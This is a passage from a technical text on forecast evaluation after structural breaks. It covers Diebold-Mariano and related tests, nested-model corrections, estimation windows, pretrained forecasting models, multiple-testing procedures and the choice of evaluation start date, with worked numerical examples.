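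Volatility often changes along with accuracy after a break, which creates a further difficulty for these tests. In the two-regime example, splitting the sample at the true date reduces the sum of squares by 104. Dividing by the average variance of 8.1 gives a statistic of 12.8, well above the 5% critical value of about 8.7. But the 100 calm periods dominate the average variance, which makes the post-break mean look far more precise than it is. Allowing each regime its own variance gives a statistic of (2.5/1.46)² = 2.9, which is not significant.

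A test for a change in the mean of d_t can find a change in relative accuracy even when the relative RMSE is constant. Suppose the relative RMSE stays at 0.90 while the benchmark's MSE rises from 1 to 4. The mean of d_t then rises from 0.19 to 0.76, and a test with enough data will detect this change. Harvey and colleagues describe a proposal to divide the mean of d_t in each period by its standard deviation. They reject it because two methods with the same average MSE could then count as unequal.

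Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga (2026), in *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy*, adapt the fluctuation test to shorter episodes. Their window contains 0.3 × n^0.65 forecasts, rounded down (3 for n = 50 and 14 for n = 400), so its share of the sample shrinks as n grows. They rescale the largest window statistic by constants that depend on n and the window length, then compare it with 3.66, the 5% critical value from extreme value theory. The short windows also limit the effect of parameter estimation error. Another version divides each d_t by a local standard deviation, so that changes in volatility do not look like changes in accuracy.

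That protection reduced false rejections in simulations where Demetrescu and colleagues multiplied the variances and covariances of the data by five for the last fifth of the sample. The unprotected fluctuation test with the same short window rejected a true null 34% of the time at n = 50 and about 50% at n = 100. The protected version of their own test rejected it 12% to 13% of the time at n = 50 and came close to 5% only with 300 or 400 forecasts.

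The power results show how much data the method needs. Demetrescu and colleagues simulated a method that is better only in the last fifth of the sample, and another case in which each method has the advantage once, one in the first tenth and the other in the last. The rejection rates varied slightly with the length of the estimation sample:

| Forecasts | Better in last fifth: rolling-window test | Better in last fifth: DM | Opposite advantages: rolling-window test | Opposite advantages: DM |
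|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3% | 7–8% | 2% | 5% |
| 100 | 8–9% | 10% | 6–7% | 4% |
| 400 | 34–38% | 30–37% | 34–36% | 3% |

When each model is more accurate in a different period, the new test detects about a third of the differences with 400 forecasts, while the DM test detects almost none. With 50 forecasts, the new test rejects less often than a test that ignores the data and rejects at random 5% of the time.

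For a sample of 24 forecasts the options are therefore as follows:

| Test | Null hypothesis | With 24 forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| DM with local means | Equal accuracy on average | Local means track single observations; smallest n simulated is 75 |
| Fluctuation | Equal accuracy in every period | Window of about 7; unreliable if volatility changes |
| Sup-Wald, UDmax | Constant difference in accuracy | Some segments have only 4 forecasts |
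| Robust rolling window | Equal accuracy in every period | Window of 2; almost no power |
| S test | Suspect period is like the others | Usable for one known date |
| MAX | Monitored periods are like the others | Usable for one monitored period |

The first four tests are useful mainly on the long record that includes the break, where they can show whether the pre-break results still apply. None can reliably detect a second change within a short post-break sample.

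### Rankings before and after a break

Relative accuracy does change in long records. Demetrescu and colleagues examined forecasts of US output, inflation, unemployment and housing starts, with 124 to 227 quarters per comparison. The Survey of Professional Forecasters was more accurate than simple statistical methods mainly in recessions, and about as accurate in calmer times. In the UK house price data, the two models were about equally accurate in the middle of the sample and differed near its ends.

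The relative accuracy of two forecasts can change without changing which one is more accurate. Martins and Perron tested an exchange-rate model based on interest rates against a random walk. For the British pound, their tests strongly rejected constant relative accuracy, yet the model was not significantly better than the random walk in any part of the sample.

Apparent reversals in relative accuracy are common when the post-break sample is short. Goulet Coulombe's LGB+ paper ranks machine-learning models separately before and after the pandemic, and for some variables the later sample has only 13 quarters (2022Q1 to 2025Q1). Suppose a model's true RMSE relative to a benchmark is 0.90 in both periods and its errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the benchmark's. If the errors are normal and uncorrelated over time, the model will still have a higher RMSE than the benchmark in about 27% of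 13-quarter samples, and so will seem to have lost its advantage.

By the power formula used earlier, the DM test cannot reach 80% power with 13 forecasts at that correlation, however large the improvement. A table of post-pandemic rankings for 13 quarters therefore describes those quarters, but it is weak evidence that the pandemic changed which model is better.

Simulations avoid this problem because they can repeat the same break thousands of times. The corrected-combination simulations, in which the challenger's MSE was 11% above the benchmark's after the break, separate the first 12 post-break periods from the rest. This division is sensible because a method that learns from its past errors may do badly until enough post-break errors have accumulated, then recover.

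A real forecaster sees those 12 periods only once. If the challenger's true MSE is 11% higher and the errors are as assumed above, the challenger will have the lower sample MSE in about 38% of samples of 12. The average over 5,000 samples is a good reason to distrust the pre-break ranking, but a forecaster can't use it to determine which method to use after a particular break.

### Whether to evaluate the break itself

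Iacone and colleagues recommend leaving short periods of extreme instability out of the evaluation. Harvey and colleagues did so by ending their US output sample in 2019, arguing that growth forecasts were unreliable during the pandemic. This is sound advice for the DM test, because three quarterly observations can cancel the evidence from the other 80.

Analysts should still report the ratio both with and without those periods, as in the wheat-market example, because dropping them can change it in either direction. Without 2020, the ratio for the survey's GDP nowcasts worsens from 0.40 to 0.47. Without the first two of the nine Bank of England forecasts, the Bank's relative RMSE against the 2% benchmark improves from 0.66 to 0.46.

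The forecast horizon is a natural place to split the errors that follow a break. With forecasts made h periods ahead, those for the first h periods after the break were made before it, so their errors show how badly each method does when a break comes without warning. Later errors show how well each method works once some data from the new regime are available. A bank choosing a method for the next two years of a new regime should give more weight to the later errors, while one preparing for the next crisis should look at both, although a single break provides roughly one observation for that purpose.

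Separate RMSE ratios for the two groups serve both users, and the analyst can run the DM or MDM test on the later group alone. The dates that divide the groups should come from the event, such as the start of a lockdown or a war, not from a plot of d_t. An analyst who drops the periods with the largest loss differentials will often remove the evidence that one method handles shocks better.

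## Models estimated on little post-break data, and nested benchmarks

After a break, the forecaster has to divide the few new observations between refitting the models and evaluating them. The length of the estimation window affects how many forecasts remain, how accurate the methods are, and what we can conclude from a DM test of their forecasts, especially when the benchmark is a special case of the challenger.

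### When old data still help

Dropping the pre-break data removes a bias but makes the estimates noisier. Take a series that fluctuates around a mean with a standard deviation of 1, and suppose the mean shifts by δ at a known date, with T₁ observations before the break and T₂ after it. The forecast is an average of past values. If the forecaster averages only the post-break values, the expected squared error is

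1 + 1/T₂,

where the 1 is the noise in the target period and 1/T₂ is the error in the estimated mean. Averaging all T = T₁ + T₂ values reduces the estimation error but pulls the forecast towards the old mean. The expected squared error is then

1 + 1/T + (T₁/T)²δ².

With 100 observations before the break, the two forecasts have these expected squared errors:

| Post-break observations | Post-break data only | All data, δ = 0.25 | All data, δ = 0.5 |
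|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.167 | 1.065 | 1.232 |
| 12 | 1.083 | 1.059 | 1.208 |
| 24 | 1.042 | 1.049 | 1.171 |
| 48 | 1.021 | 1.035 | 1.121 |

If the mean shifts by a quarter of a standard deviation, the old data improve the forecast until there are about 19 new observations, but if it shifts by half a standard deviation, they worsen the forecast in every row.

Setting the two expressions equal shows that the full sample forecasts at least as well if

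ζ = δ² / (1/T₁ + 1/T₂) ≤ 1.

Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, derive this condition for regression models in general. The denominator is the squared standard error of the estimated shift, so old data are worth keeping when the break is smaller than the standard error of its estimate. In a regression, δ is the change in the forecast, which is the change in the parameters multiplied by the current values of the predictors. A large break in a slope is therefore harmless in a month when the old and new regression lines give the same forecast.

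### Testing whether a break matters for forecasting

Boot and Pick test the null hypothesis ζ = 1, at which the two forecasts are equally accurate, whereas an ordinary break test has the null hypothesis ζ = 0, meaning no break. Their statistic W is the squared ratio of the estimated shift to its standard error. At the 5% level, its critical value is 7.00, compared with 3.84 for the ordinary test, so the estimated shift has to be about 2.6 standard errors from zero rather than 1.96.

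These values assume a known break date. If the forecaster has to estimate the date, the post-break window may start too early or too late, which makes the post-break forecast less accurate. The break must then be larger before dropping the old data improves the forecast. According to Boot and Pick, the threshold is about 1.2 standard errors for a break 85% of the way through the sample and 3 for a break 15% of the way through. In a sample of 160 months with a break 24 months before the end, the estimated mean has to shift by 0.75 standard deviations before the test rejects at the 5% level, compared with 0.59 if the date is known.

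Like the standard tests, their main version excludes breaks in the last 15% of the sample, so it can miss a recent break. An online appendix reduces the excluded share to 5%.

Boot and Pick find that, in a large set of US macroeconomic series, breaks that matter for forecasting are two to three times less common than a standard break test suggests. Forecasts that responded only to those breaks had a substantially lower average MSE than forecasts that responded to every break the standard test found.

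When the evidence is unclear, using the test means keeping the full sample. With 100 observations before the break and 24 after it, an estimated shift of 0.5 gives W = 4.8, and the test does not reject. Yet if the true shift is 0.5, the expected squared error is 1.17 for the full-sample forecast and 1.04 for the post-break one. A forecaster with no reason to favour either forecast could switch to the post-break one whenever W exceeds 2, because W averages ζ + 1 when the break date is known.

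A forecaster can also take a weighted average of the full-sample and post-break forecasts instead of choosing one. The expected squared error is smallest when the full-sample forecast has weight 1/(1 + ζ), and in practice W replaces ζ. For W = 4.8 the weight is 17%. Boot and Pick find, however, that when the break is small and its date uncertain, this combination is less accurate than the full-sample forecast alone, because it gives too much weight to a badly estimated post-break model.

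Eklund and colleagues propose a schedule that does not depend on the size of the break. The forecaster monitors for a break, waits until the new model can be estimated, and then raises its weight in equal steps from zero to one. Eklund and colleagues also study methods that need no break date, including rolling windows, averages of forecasts from many windows, and exponential weighting, which gives older observations steadily less weight. When breaks in the mean recur, exponential weighting has the lowest MSE in long samples, followed by rolling windows and then averaging. They find no clear ranking for one-time breaks, though averaging often helped in their simulations and did little harm when changes were small or rare.

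A short estimation window also increases forecast error more for larger models. A regression with k parameters estimated on R observations has an expected squared error about k/R higher than it would with known parameters. With five parameters and 24 observations, estimation adds about 21% to the squared error, or 10% to the RMSE, whereas a random walk has no estimated parameters. The regression's relative RMSE against the random walk therefore falls below 1 only if its predictors reduce the error by more than estimation increases it.

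### The same break under three methods

How quickly a method recovers from a break also depends on how much history it uses. *SynForecast* (Sprangers, Challu and colleagues, 2026) isolates this effect with simulated data. The paper generates sets of 300 monthly series with 144 observations each, then adds one level shift of three times the typical standard deviation to a copy of each series. Three methods forecast the last 18 months of both versions. Seasonal naive repeats the values of the previous year, AutoETS fits exponential smoothing to the whole history, and NHITS is a small neural network that uses only the latest 18 observations.

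The errors below are mean absolute scaled errors, with the series before the shift was added as the scale:

| Position of the break | Seasonal naive | AutoETS | NHITS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 1.01 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| 72 months before the forecast | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| 36 months before | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 18 months before | 1.01 | 0.89 | 1.05 |
| 6 months before | 2.15 | 0.96 | 2.11 |
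| 1 month before | 2.63 | 2.25 | 2.62 |
| 6 months after | 2.15 | 2.09 | 2.05 |

No method is accurate when the break comes after the forecast is made or only a month before. Six months after the break, AutoETS's error is almost back to normal, while the other two methods still have more than twice their usual error. Three years after the break, the network is again the most accurate because the old level has left its input window. AutoETS still makes slightly larger errors than it would have without the break.

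An analyst who compared AutoETS with NHITS on forecasts made in the first year after this break would therefore choose a different method from one who used forecasts made in the fourth year. A single relative RMSE for the whole post-break sample would average over the recovery.

The experiment covers only one kind of break, a large, clean shift in level. The NHITS value at 18 months is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.23. Sprangers and colleagues work for Nixtla, which develops the software they used to generate the data.

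### Two meanings of equal accuracy

When models have estimated parameters, "equally accurate" can refer to the models as estimated or to the models with their true parameters. Suppose the benchmark always forecasts zero, and the challenger forecasts the average of the last 24 observations. The series has a true mean of μ and noise with variance 1. The benchmark's expected squared error is 1 + μ², and the challenger's is 1 + 1/24:

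| True mean μ | Benchmark | Challenger | More accurate as estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.042 | Benchmark |
| 0.10 | 1.010 | 1.042 | Benchmark |
| 0.204 | 1.042 | 1.042 | Neither |
| 0.40 | 1.160 | 1.042 | Challenger |

With μ = 0.10, the benchmark forecasts better even though its mean is wrong, because the true mean is too small to estimate well from 24 observations.

Tests of population accuracy assess whether the challenger would forecast better if its parameters were known exactly. In this example, their null is μ = 0. Kenneth West developed the theory in 1996, and Clark and McCracken describe it in their survey. Estimation error generally adds to the variance of the mean loss differential, but this effect is negligible in two common cases. One is when there are few forecasts relative to the estimation sample, which is rarely true after a break. The other is when the analyst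 fits two non-nested models by least squares and compares their squared errors. Least squares minimises the squared error, so small errors in the parameters have almost no effect on the mean differential. An ordinary DM test is then valid in large samples.

Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, instead test the accuracy of the forecasts with estimation error included. In the example, their null is μ = 0.204 (or −0.204). Their theory keeps the estimation window at a fixed length while the number of forecasts grows, so estimation error never disappears. The statistic is still the mean loss differential divided by its standard error, and it can compare nested models. Clark and McCracken note that the theory's main restriction is that it covers rolling windows but not expanding ones, since the estimation error of an expanding window shrinks towards zero.

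The first kind of test suits an economist who wants to know whether, say, unemployment helps to predict inflation at all, but someone choosing a forecasting method for next month needs the second.

### Why nesting distorts the DM statistic

Under the population null, a nested benchmark and its challenger are the same model. With known parameters, their errors would be identical and every loss differential would be zero. The differential would then have zero variance, which violates the DM test's assumption of a positive variance and makes the statistic zero divided by zero.

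With estimated parameters the statistic can be computed, but it is not centred on zero. In the example, let μ = 0 and suppose the forecaster estimates the challenger's mean once, from R observations, and gets m. The benchmark's error in each period is the noise, ε, and the challenger's is ε − m. The loss differential is

d_t = ε² − (ε − m)² = 2mε − m².

The first term averages to zero. The second is the cost of estimating a parameter whose true value is zero, and it always favours the benchmark. Dividing the mean of d_t by its standard error, 2|m|/√n, gives approximately

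DM = Z − |m|√n / 2,

where Z is a standard normal variable. Because m has a standard deviation of 1/√R, the second term averages 0.40 when n = R. A one-sided test at the 5% level then rejects a true null only 2.4% of the time. It also loses power, since a useful challenger has to overcome the same handicap.

The distortion grows with the ratio of n to R and with the number of extra parameters, so the DM statistic has no single reference distribution for nested models. Clark and McCracken derived critical values for many cases, but when forecasts overlap or the variance of the errors changes, the critical values generally depend on the data. The analyst can then use a bootstrap, simulating data in which the extra predictor is useless, repeating the whole forecasting exercise on each simulated sample, and comparing the actual statistic with the simulated ones.

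### The Clark-West adjustment

West and Clark (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, propose a simpler remedy, which is to estimate the handicap and remove it. Let f_b and f_c be the benchmark's and the challenger's forecasts. The adjusted loss differential is

cw_t = e²_b,t − [e²_c,t − (f_b,t − f_c,t)²].

In the example, the squared gap between the forecasts is m², so cw_t = 2mε. This has mean zero, and the statistic is exactly Z. In general, the correction is approximate, and the test with normal critical values rejects a true null slightly less often than it should.

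The difference between the forecasts is minus the difference between their errors, so the formula reduces to cw_t = 2e_b,t(e_b,t − e_c,t). This is twice the differential used earlier to test forecast encompassing, so the two tests give the same statistic. The Clark-West test therefore checks whether the challenger contains information that the benchmark lacks. It is one-sided because, in the population, the larger model cannot forecast worse than the smaller one.

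The Clark-West test can reject the benchmark even when the challenger has the higher RMSE. For example, if over 48 one-step forecasts the benchmark's MSE is 1.00, the challenger's is 1.02, and the average squared gap between the forecasts is 0.40, then the relative RMSE is 1.01 and the mean of cw_t is 1.00 − (1.02 − 0.40) = 0.38. If the standard deviation of cw_t is 1.32, the standard error is 0.19 and the statistic is 2.0, which is significant at the 5% level. The extra predictor is probably useful, but the challenger as estimated has not forecast better. A forecaster could give the challenger some weight in a combination, or switch to it once there are more data.

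A table that shows a Clark-West p-value beside a relative RMSE is easy to misread, because the p-value tests the model as if its parameters were known, while the relative RMSE measures the accuracy of the forecasts a user would have received.

### McCracken's criticism of the finite-sample test

Giacomini and White intended their test for both fixed and rolling windows, but McCracken (2019), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, shows that it fails when the window is fixed. He uses the same pair of forecasts as the example above, zero and an estimated mean, and sets μ so that the two are equally accurate on average over all possible estimation samples. But a forecaster with a fixed window has only one estimation sample. If its mean is close to μ, the challenger is better in every later period; otherwise, the benchmark is better. This difference becomes easier to detect as the number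 of forecasts grows, so the test eventually rejects a true null every time.

His simulations show this at a nominal 5%, with normal critical values and an estimation window of 25 observations:

| Window | Horizon | n = 25 | n = 75 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1 | 15% | 24% | 70% |
| Fixed | 3 | 23% | 29% | 72% |
| Fixed | 12 | 28% | 33% | 73% |
| Rolling | 1 | 7% | 5% | 3% |
| Rolling | 3 | 12% | 7% | 4% |
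| Rolling | 12 | 20% | 11% | 7% |

Rolling windows work much better, but two consecutive windows of 25 observations share 24 of them, so their estimation errors are nearly the same. The loss differential is therefore correlated at up to 24 lags even for one-step forecasts, while the usual formula allows for only h − 1 lags.

The counterexample in *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability* (McCracken, 2020, *Econometrica*) also corrects Diebold's claim that the DM statistic has a normal distribution under Assumption DM, the stability condition introduced earlier. McCracken's fixed-window differentials meet that condition, but their autocovariances stay the same at every lag instead of dying out, and the statistic diverges.

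Despite this criticism, a fixed window can still be used to compare two forecasting rules with their current parameters. Given the forecaster's actual estimate, the differentials in the example are independent, and the DM test makes this comparison correctly. A central bank that will keep its model's current parameters can therefore test the model this way. The result does not extend to the same model refitted on other data.

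### Diebold's objection

Diebold objects to using the Diebold-Mariano test to decide which of two models is better. He and Mariano designed it for forecasts whose origin may be unknown, such as those from surveys, market prices or expert judgement. Comparing models this way requires holding back part of the data for evaluation, and he argues that tests using the full sample are more powerful. For two nested linear regressions with normal errors, the best test is the F-test on all the data. Information criteria such as the AIC can compare larger sets of models.

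In his formulas, the Akaike criterion for a linear regression with k parameters and T observations is the in-sample MSE multiplied by e^(2k/T), and the Schwarz criterion is the in-sample MSE multiplied by T^(k/T). With 48 post-break observations, a challenger with two more parameters than the benchmark has to reduce the in-sample MSE by 8% to match it on the Akaike criterion and by 15% on the Schwarz criterion. Both criteria use all 48 observations, whereas an out-of-sample comparison might evaluate forecasts for only 24.

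The title of a later *Econometrica* paper, *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics*, supports part of his case. A Wald statistic is a standard way to test whether coefficients are zero. If an out-of-sample test of nested models amounts to a test of coefficients, there is little reason to hold data out of estimation for it.

Someone forecasting after a break has two good replies. First, they are choosing between forecasts, estimation error included, not trying to find the true model. Giacomini and White's version of the test addresses that choice directly. Second, full-sample methods gain their power by assuming that one model holds for the whole sample, and including data from before the break undermines that assumption. Diebold himself lists model comparison under structural change as an open problem. He also accepts that out-of-sample results can show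 how methods performed in particular episodes, provided that the analyst uses the data as first published, not as later revised.

The objection is strongest when both candidates are small regressions fitted only to post-break data. An information criterion is then a sensible check on a DM test with little power. The objection is weakest when the challenger is a survey or a machine-learning model, because the number of parameters is then undefined or a poor guide to overfitting.

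### Which test suits a few dozen forecasts

The choice follows from what the analyst wants to know:

| Question | Estimation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Which method forecasts better as it will be used? | Refitted every period | MDM at one step, fixed-smoothing at longer horizons |
| Does the larger model contain extra information? | Refitted every period | Clark-West, one-sided |
| Is this fitted model better, with its parameters unchanged? | Estimated once | MDM at one step, fixed-smoothing at longer horizons |

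The first row is the usual case after a break, and it applies to nested models too. The theory requires a rolling window that is short compared with the number of forecasts, which a sample of 48 months can hardly provide. A 12-month window leaves 36 one-step forecasts, but few models can be estimated on 12 observations. The available evidence suggests that the test mostly errs on the side of caution at short horizons. In simulations that Clark and McCracken report, one-sided tests with normal critical values rejected a true null slightly too rarely. This error was smaller with expanding windows, which the theory excludes, than with rolling ones.

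Low power is the greater difficulty. In McCracken's rolling-window simulations with 25 one-step forecasts, the test rejected 7% of the time when the methods were equally accurate and 8% to 10% of the time when he made their accuracy unequal by lengthening the window.

Giacomini and White also proposed a conditional test of whether the latest loss differential helps predict the next one. A forecaster could use it to switch methods as conditions change, but it needs far more data. McCracken found that, with 25 forecasts and an estimation window of 25, a nominal 5% test rejected a true null 11% of the time for one-step forecasts and 28% for three-step forecasts.

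The Clark-West test is less reliable when forecasts overlap. Normal critical values work reasonably well at one step but lead to too many rejections at longer horizons because, as in the DM test, the long-run variance is poorly estimated. Clark and McCracken find that a better variance estimator can reduce the problem. With a few dozen forecasts, the analyst can at least apply the 1997 correction to the mean of cw_t, or use bootstrap critical values, which Clark and McCracken found accurate at long horizons for the population null.

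### Pretrained models

Some recent forecasting models, such as Amazon's Chronos and Google's TimesFM, need no refitting. They are neural networks trained in advance on a very large collection of time series, and they forecast a new series from its recent values alone. Because they need no estimation window, more observations are available for evaluation. With 48 months since the break, there can be up to 48 one-month-ahead forecasts instead of the 24 that remain after a two-year estimation window, and 37 twelve-month-ahead forecasts instead of 13. The extra forecasts can be compared only with a benchmark that also needs no post-break estimation.

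The earliest of these forecasts still depend on old data, because most of the network's input values come from before the break. The NHITS results above show how much this can matter until the break has left the input window. Some pretrained models use thousands of past values as input.

Pretraining can make up for a short history. Sprangers and colleagues trained a small network only on synthetic series and compared it with the same network trained on the target series. The pretrained network's error was 26% lower with 36 months of data, but 9% higher with the full histories. Further training on the 36 months raised the pretrained network's error by 27%. AutoETS beat every version, with a scaled error of 1.15 at 36 months against 1.41 for the best learned model. These networks had fewer than 200,000 parameters, whereas Chronos-2 has 120 million. Sprangers and colleagues cite studies in which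 much larger pretrained models beat statistical methods. Their short histories are the most recent parts of ordinary series, not samples that follow a break.

The drawback of pretraining is that the training data may contain the test period. TimesFM's training data include M4, a public collection of series from a forecasting competition, so its results on M4 are partly in-sample. The overlap can be less obvious in economic data. Euro-area inflation for 2022 contains information about the same energy shock that hit the United Kingdom, so a model trained on it has an overlap with British test data even if its developers left out every British series.

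A clean evaluation uses only forecasts made after the training data end. Suppose the break was 48 months ago and the training data stop 12 months ago. That leaves 12 forecasts one month ahead and one forecast twelve months ahead, as many as for a model that needs 36 months of post-break data for estimation. If the developers do not disclose when the training data end, the analyst can start from the model's release date, which is safe but leaves even fewer forecasts. Forecasts from before the cut-off can be reported separately, since they may overstate the pretrained model's accuracy but not the benchmark's.

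Models trained only on synthetic series, such as ForecastPFN and TempoPFN, avoid most of this problem because their training data contain no real outturns. Their developers may still have chosen between model versions by testing them on real series from the same period, so an analyst should also check which data they used for that choice.

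## Many methods, many series and chosen start dates

An analyst who tries many methods, series or evaluation periods and reports the best result will usually overstate the winning method's accuracy, because part of its lead is luck. A test's 5% error rate applies to one comparison that the analyst chose before seeing the data.

### Two hundred tests in one table

Many forecasting papers print a table of relative RMSEs and put a star beside each one that is significant under a Diebold-Mariano test. With 10 methods, 4 horizons and 5 variables, the table contains 200 tests. If every method is exactly as accurate as the benchmark, tests at the 5% level will still produce about 10 stars.

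The average number of false stars is 10 even if the tests are correlated, but correlation makes them cluster. Similar methods make similar errors, and forecasts of one variable at neighbouring horizons miss the same shocks. A row of four stars for one method may therefore come from a single lucky episode.

Holm's procedure limits the chance of one or more false stars in the table to 5%. The analyst compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/200, the next smallest with 0.05/199 and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. With 24 one-step forecasts, the first comparison requires a t-statistic of about 4.3 instead of 2.07. In the earlier example with 24 forecasts, this threshold cuts the power to detect a true 10% reduction in RMSE from 13% to well below 1%. After a break, it is better to choose one variable, one horizon and one challenger in advance and treat the rest of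 the table as descriptive.

### Testing the best of several challengers

White's Reality Check (2000) tests whether any of several challengers is more accurate than the benchmark. It allows for the search by comparing the best challenger's lead with the best lead that luck would produce:

1. Compute each challenger's mean loss differential against the benchmark, multiply by √n and keep the largest.
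2. Resample the n periods with replacement, in blocks if the differentials are autocorrelated. Use the same periods for every method, which preserves the correlations between methods.
3. Recompute each mean, subtract the challenger's original mean, multiply by √n and keep the largest. The subtraction makes every challenger exactly as accurate as the benchmark.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the largest value is at least as large as the original.

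Including a very poor challenger can make this test miss a good one. Suppose that over 24 one-step forecasts a good challenger has a mean loss differential of 0.45 with a standard error of 0.14. Tested alone, it has a p-value of about 0.001. Now suppose a poor challenger is added, with a mean of −3 and a standard error of 1. Step 3 centres the poor challenger's resampled mean on zero, so it exceeds 0.45 in about a third of the repetitions, and the p-value rises to about 0.33.

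Hansen's (2005) test of superior predictive ability (SPA) corrects this. It divides each mean by its standard error, so that volatile methods do not dominate. It also leaves clearly inferior methods at their negative means instead of centring them on zero. A method counts as clearly inferior if its t-statistic is below −√(2 ln ln n), which is −1.52 for 24 forecasts. The bad method has a t-statistic of −3, so it now has almost no effect on the p-value, which returns to about 0.001.

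### The Model Confidence Set

The Reality Check and the SPA test need a benchmark. The Model Confidence Set, which Hansen, Lunde and Nason introduced in 2011, treats all methods alike and produces a list of those that could be the best. As Bauer describes it, the analyst starts with every method and tests whether all are equally accurate, usually with the largest standardised difference between any two. If the test rejects, the analyst removes the worst method and repeats the test on the rest until it no longer rejects.

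In large samples, a 90% set contains the best method at least 90% of the time. Each method's p-value is the largest p-value from any test up to the one that removed it. *Realized Tail-Risk Conditional Autoregressive Expectile Models* (2026), a study of extreme financial losses, keeps a method in the 90% set if its p-value is at least 0.10 and in the stricter 75% set if it is at least 0.25.

A method's presence in the confidence set means only that the data could not exclude it, and a short sample usually gives a large set. With only two methods, a 90% set is equivalent to a two-sided test at the 10% level. With 24 forecasts and a true relative RMSE of 0.90, as in the earlier example, it excludes the worse method only about 21% of the time. Long samples can give large sets too. *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation* (2026) compares daily forecasts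 of airborne particles at European monitoring stations. It checks whether the method that won on one split of the data falls outside the confidence set from a rolling evaluation. With three methods, the winner fell outside the set at four or more of the seven horizons at only 0.24% of stations.

### What sixty forecasts can show

Gogas (2026), in *4Cast Lab*, describes a free forecasting program that runs all three procedures, and measures how often they find a real or false improvement. He simulated 300 months of data 100 times for each of four designs, trained ten machine-learning models on the first 240 months and evaluated them on the last 60. In two designs the target is a random walk, so no method can beat the no-change forecast. In the others, the best possible relative RMSE is about 0.97 (a weak signal) or 0.84 (a strong one). Each rule declared a success in this percentage of samples:

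| Rule | Random walk, unrelated predictors | Random walk, random-walk predictors | Weak signal | Strong signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of ten on the 60 months has a lower RMSE | 32 | 32 | 49 | 87 |
| Model chosen on the training data has a lower RMSE | 25 | 21 | 41 | 81 |
| The same model also passes the MDM test | 0 | 1 | 5 | 36 |
| SPA test over all ten | 1 | 5 | 9 | 43 |
| Reality Check over all ten | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

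Picking the lowest of ten ratios gives a false success in about a third of samples. The Reality Check never rejects, even when the signal is strong. The SPA test does best among the rules that control false successes, but with 60 forecasts it misses more than half of the strong signals.

The simulation also exposed a bug in an earlier version of the program. The SPA p-value should be 1 when no model beats the benchmark, but that version returned a value near zero and so rejected the null in 22% to 32% of the random-walk samples. Analysts who write their own version should check this case.

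Gogas then applied the program to the US unemployment rate, with 185 one-month-ahead forecasts from April 2010 to August 2025. The ratios below compare three models with the random walk:

| | h = 1 | h = 3 | h = 6 | h = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model chosen on the training data | 1.09 | 1.20 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| Random forest | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Gradient boosting | 1.01 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
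| SPA p-value, all ten models | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Models left in the 90% set | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The ratios range widely, but no method can be excluded at any horizon. An analyst who looked only at the test months would probably report that gradient boosting cuts the twelve-month RMSE by 19%. Gogas considers this a reasonable hypothesis to test on new data, but not established by this sample.

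Much of the uncertainty comes from April 2020, when unemployment jumped from 4.4% to 14.8%. The random walk's miss that month makes up about 86% of its total squared error at one month ahead, so the sample of 185 forecasts contains little more than one observation of large errors.

These procedures also need a complete list of the methods tried. Gogas notes that his program corrects for the ten models in one run, but not for further runs with other targets, data or settings.

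### Choosing the evaluation period

An analyst can also search over start dates. After a break, it may seem defensible to start the evaluation in the month of the shock, in the month when the series settled, or at the end of a two-year estimation window. If the analyst tries them all and reports the one that favours the challenger, the p-value is too low.

Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, measure this effect for nested models with expanding windows. They let the evaluation start anywhere between 10% and 90% of the way through the sample and record how often at least one start date gives a significant result when the extra predictors are useless:

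| Extra predictors | Nominal 10% | Nominal 5% | Nominal 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.8% | 14.8% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 33.8% | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 38.0% | 22.0% | 5.5% |

The risk of a spurious result is greatest when the evaluation sample is short. Searching only over start dates between 80% and 90% of the way through the sample pushes the false rejection rate for one predictor above 10%. Moving the start from 80% to 90% leaves the later test with only half the forecasts of the earlier one, whereas moving it from 10% to 20% leaves the evaluation sample almost unchanged. Real predictive ability is easiest to detect in long evaluation samples, so a result that is significant only for a late start is more likely to be spurious.

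Their remedy is to compute the p-value for every possible start date and compare the smallest with a stricter threshold. With one extra predictor, the smallest p-value must be below 1.3% for a true 5% test and below 2.9% for a true 10% test. They apply this to monthly US stock returns from 1926 to 2010. A model using the gap between the yields of riskier and safer corporate bonds has a smallest p-value of 3.4%, which looks significant at the 5% level but is not significant even at the 10% level after the adjustment. A model using the dividend yield has a smallest p-value below 0.1% and remains significant after the adjustment.

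Inoue and Rossi (2011), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, address the same problem for estimation windows, which ranged from 42 to 216 observations in the studies they list. They compute the test for many window lengths and use either the largest statistic or the average, with critical values that allow for the search. A single arbitrary window can also hide real predictive ability, they add, and they found stronger evidence for exchange-rate models when they searched over windows this way.

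Both remedies assume a stable relationship, so an analyst can apply them only within one regime. Their critical values also come from large-sample theory, which is doubtful for 48 months. It is simpler to consider only a few start dates. Suppose the analyst tests one-step forecasts at the 5% level, starting from each of months 1, 13, 25 and 37, which leaves 48, 36, 24 and 12 forecasts. If the loss differentials are independent and normal with a known variance, at least one of the four tests rejects a true null 12.6% of the time. Rejecting only when a test's p-value is below about 1.8% brings the rate back to 5%. An analyst who chooses one date in advance, based on the event that caused the break, needs no adjustment.

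### Testing again as new data arrive

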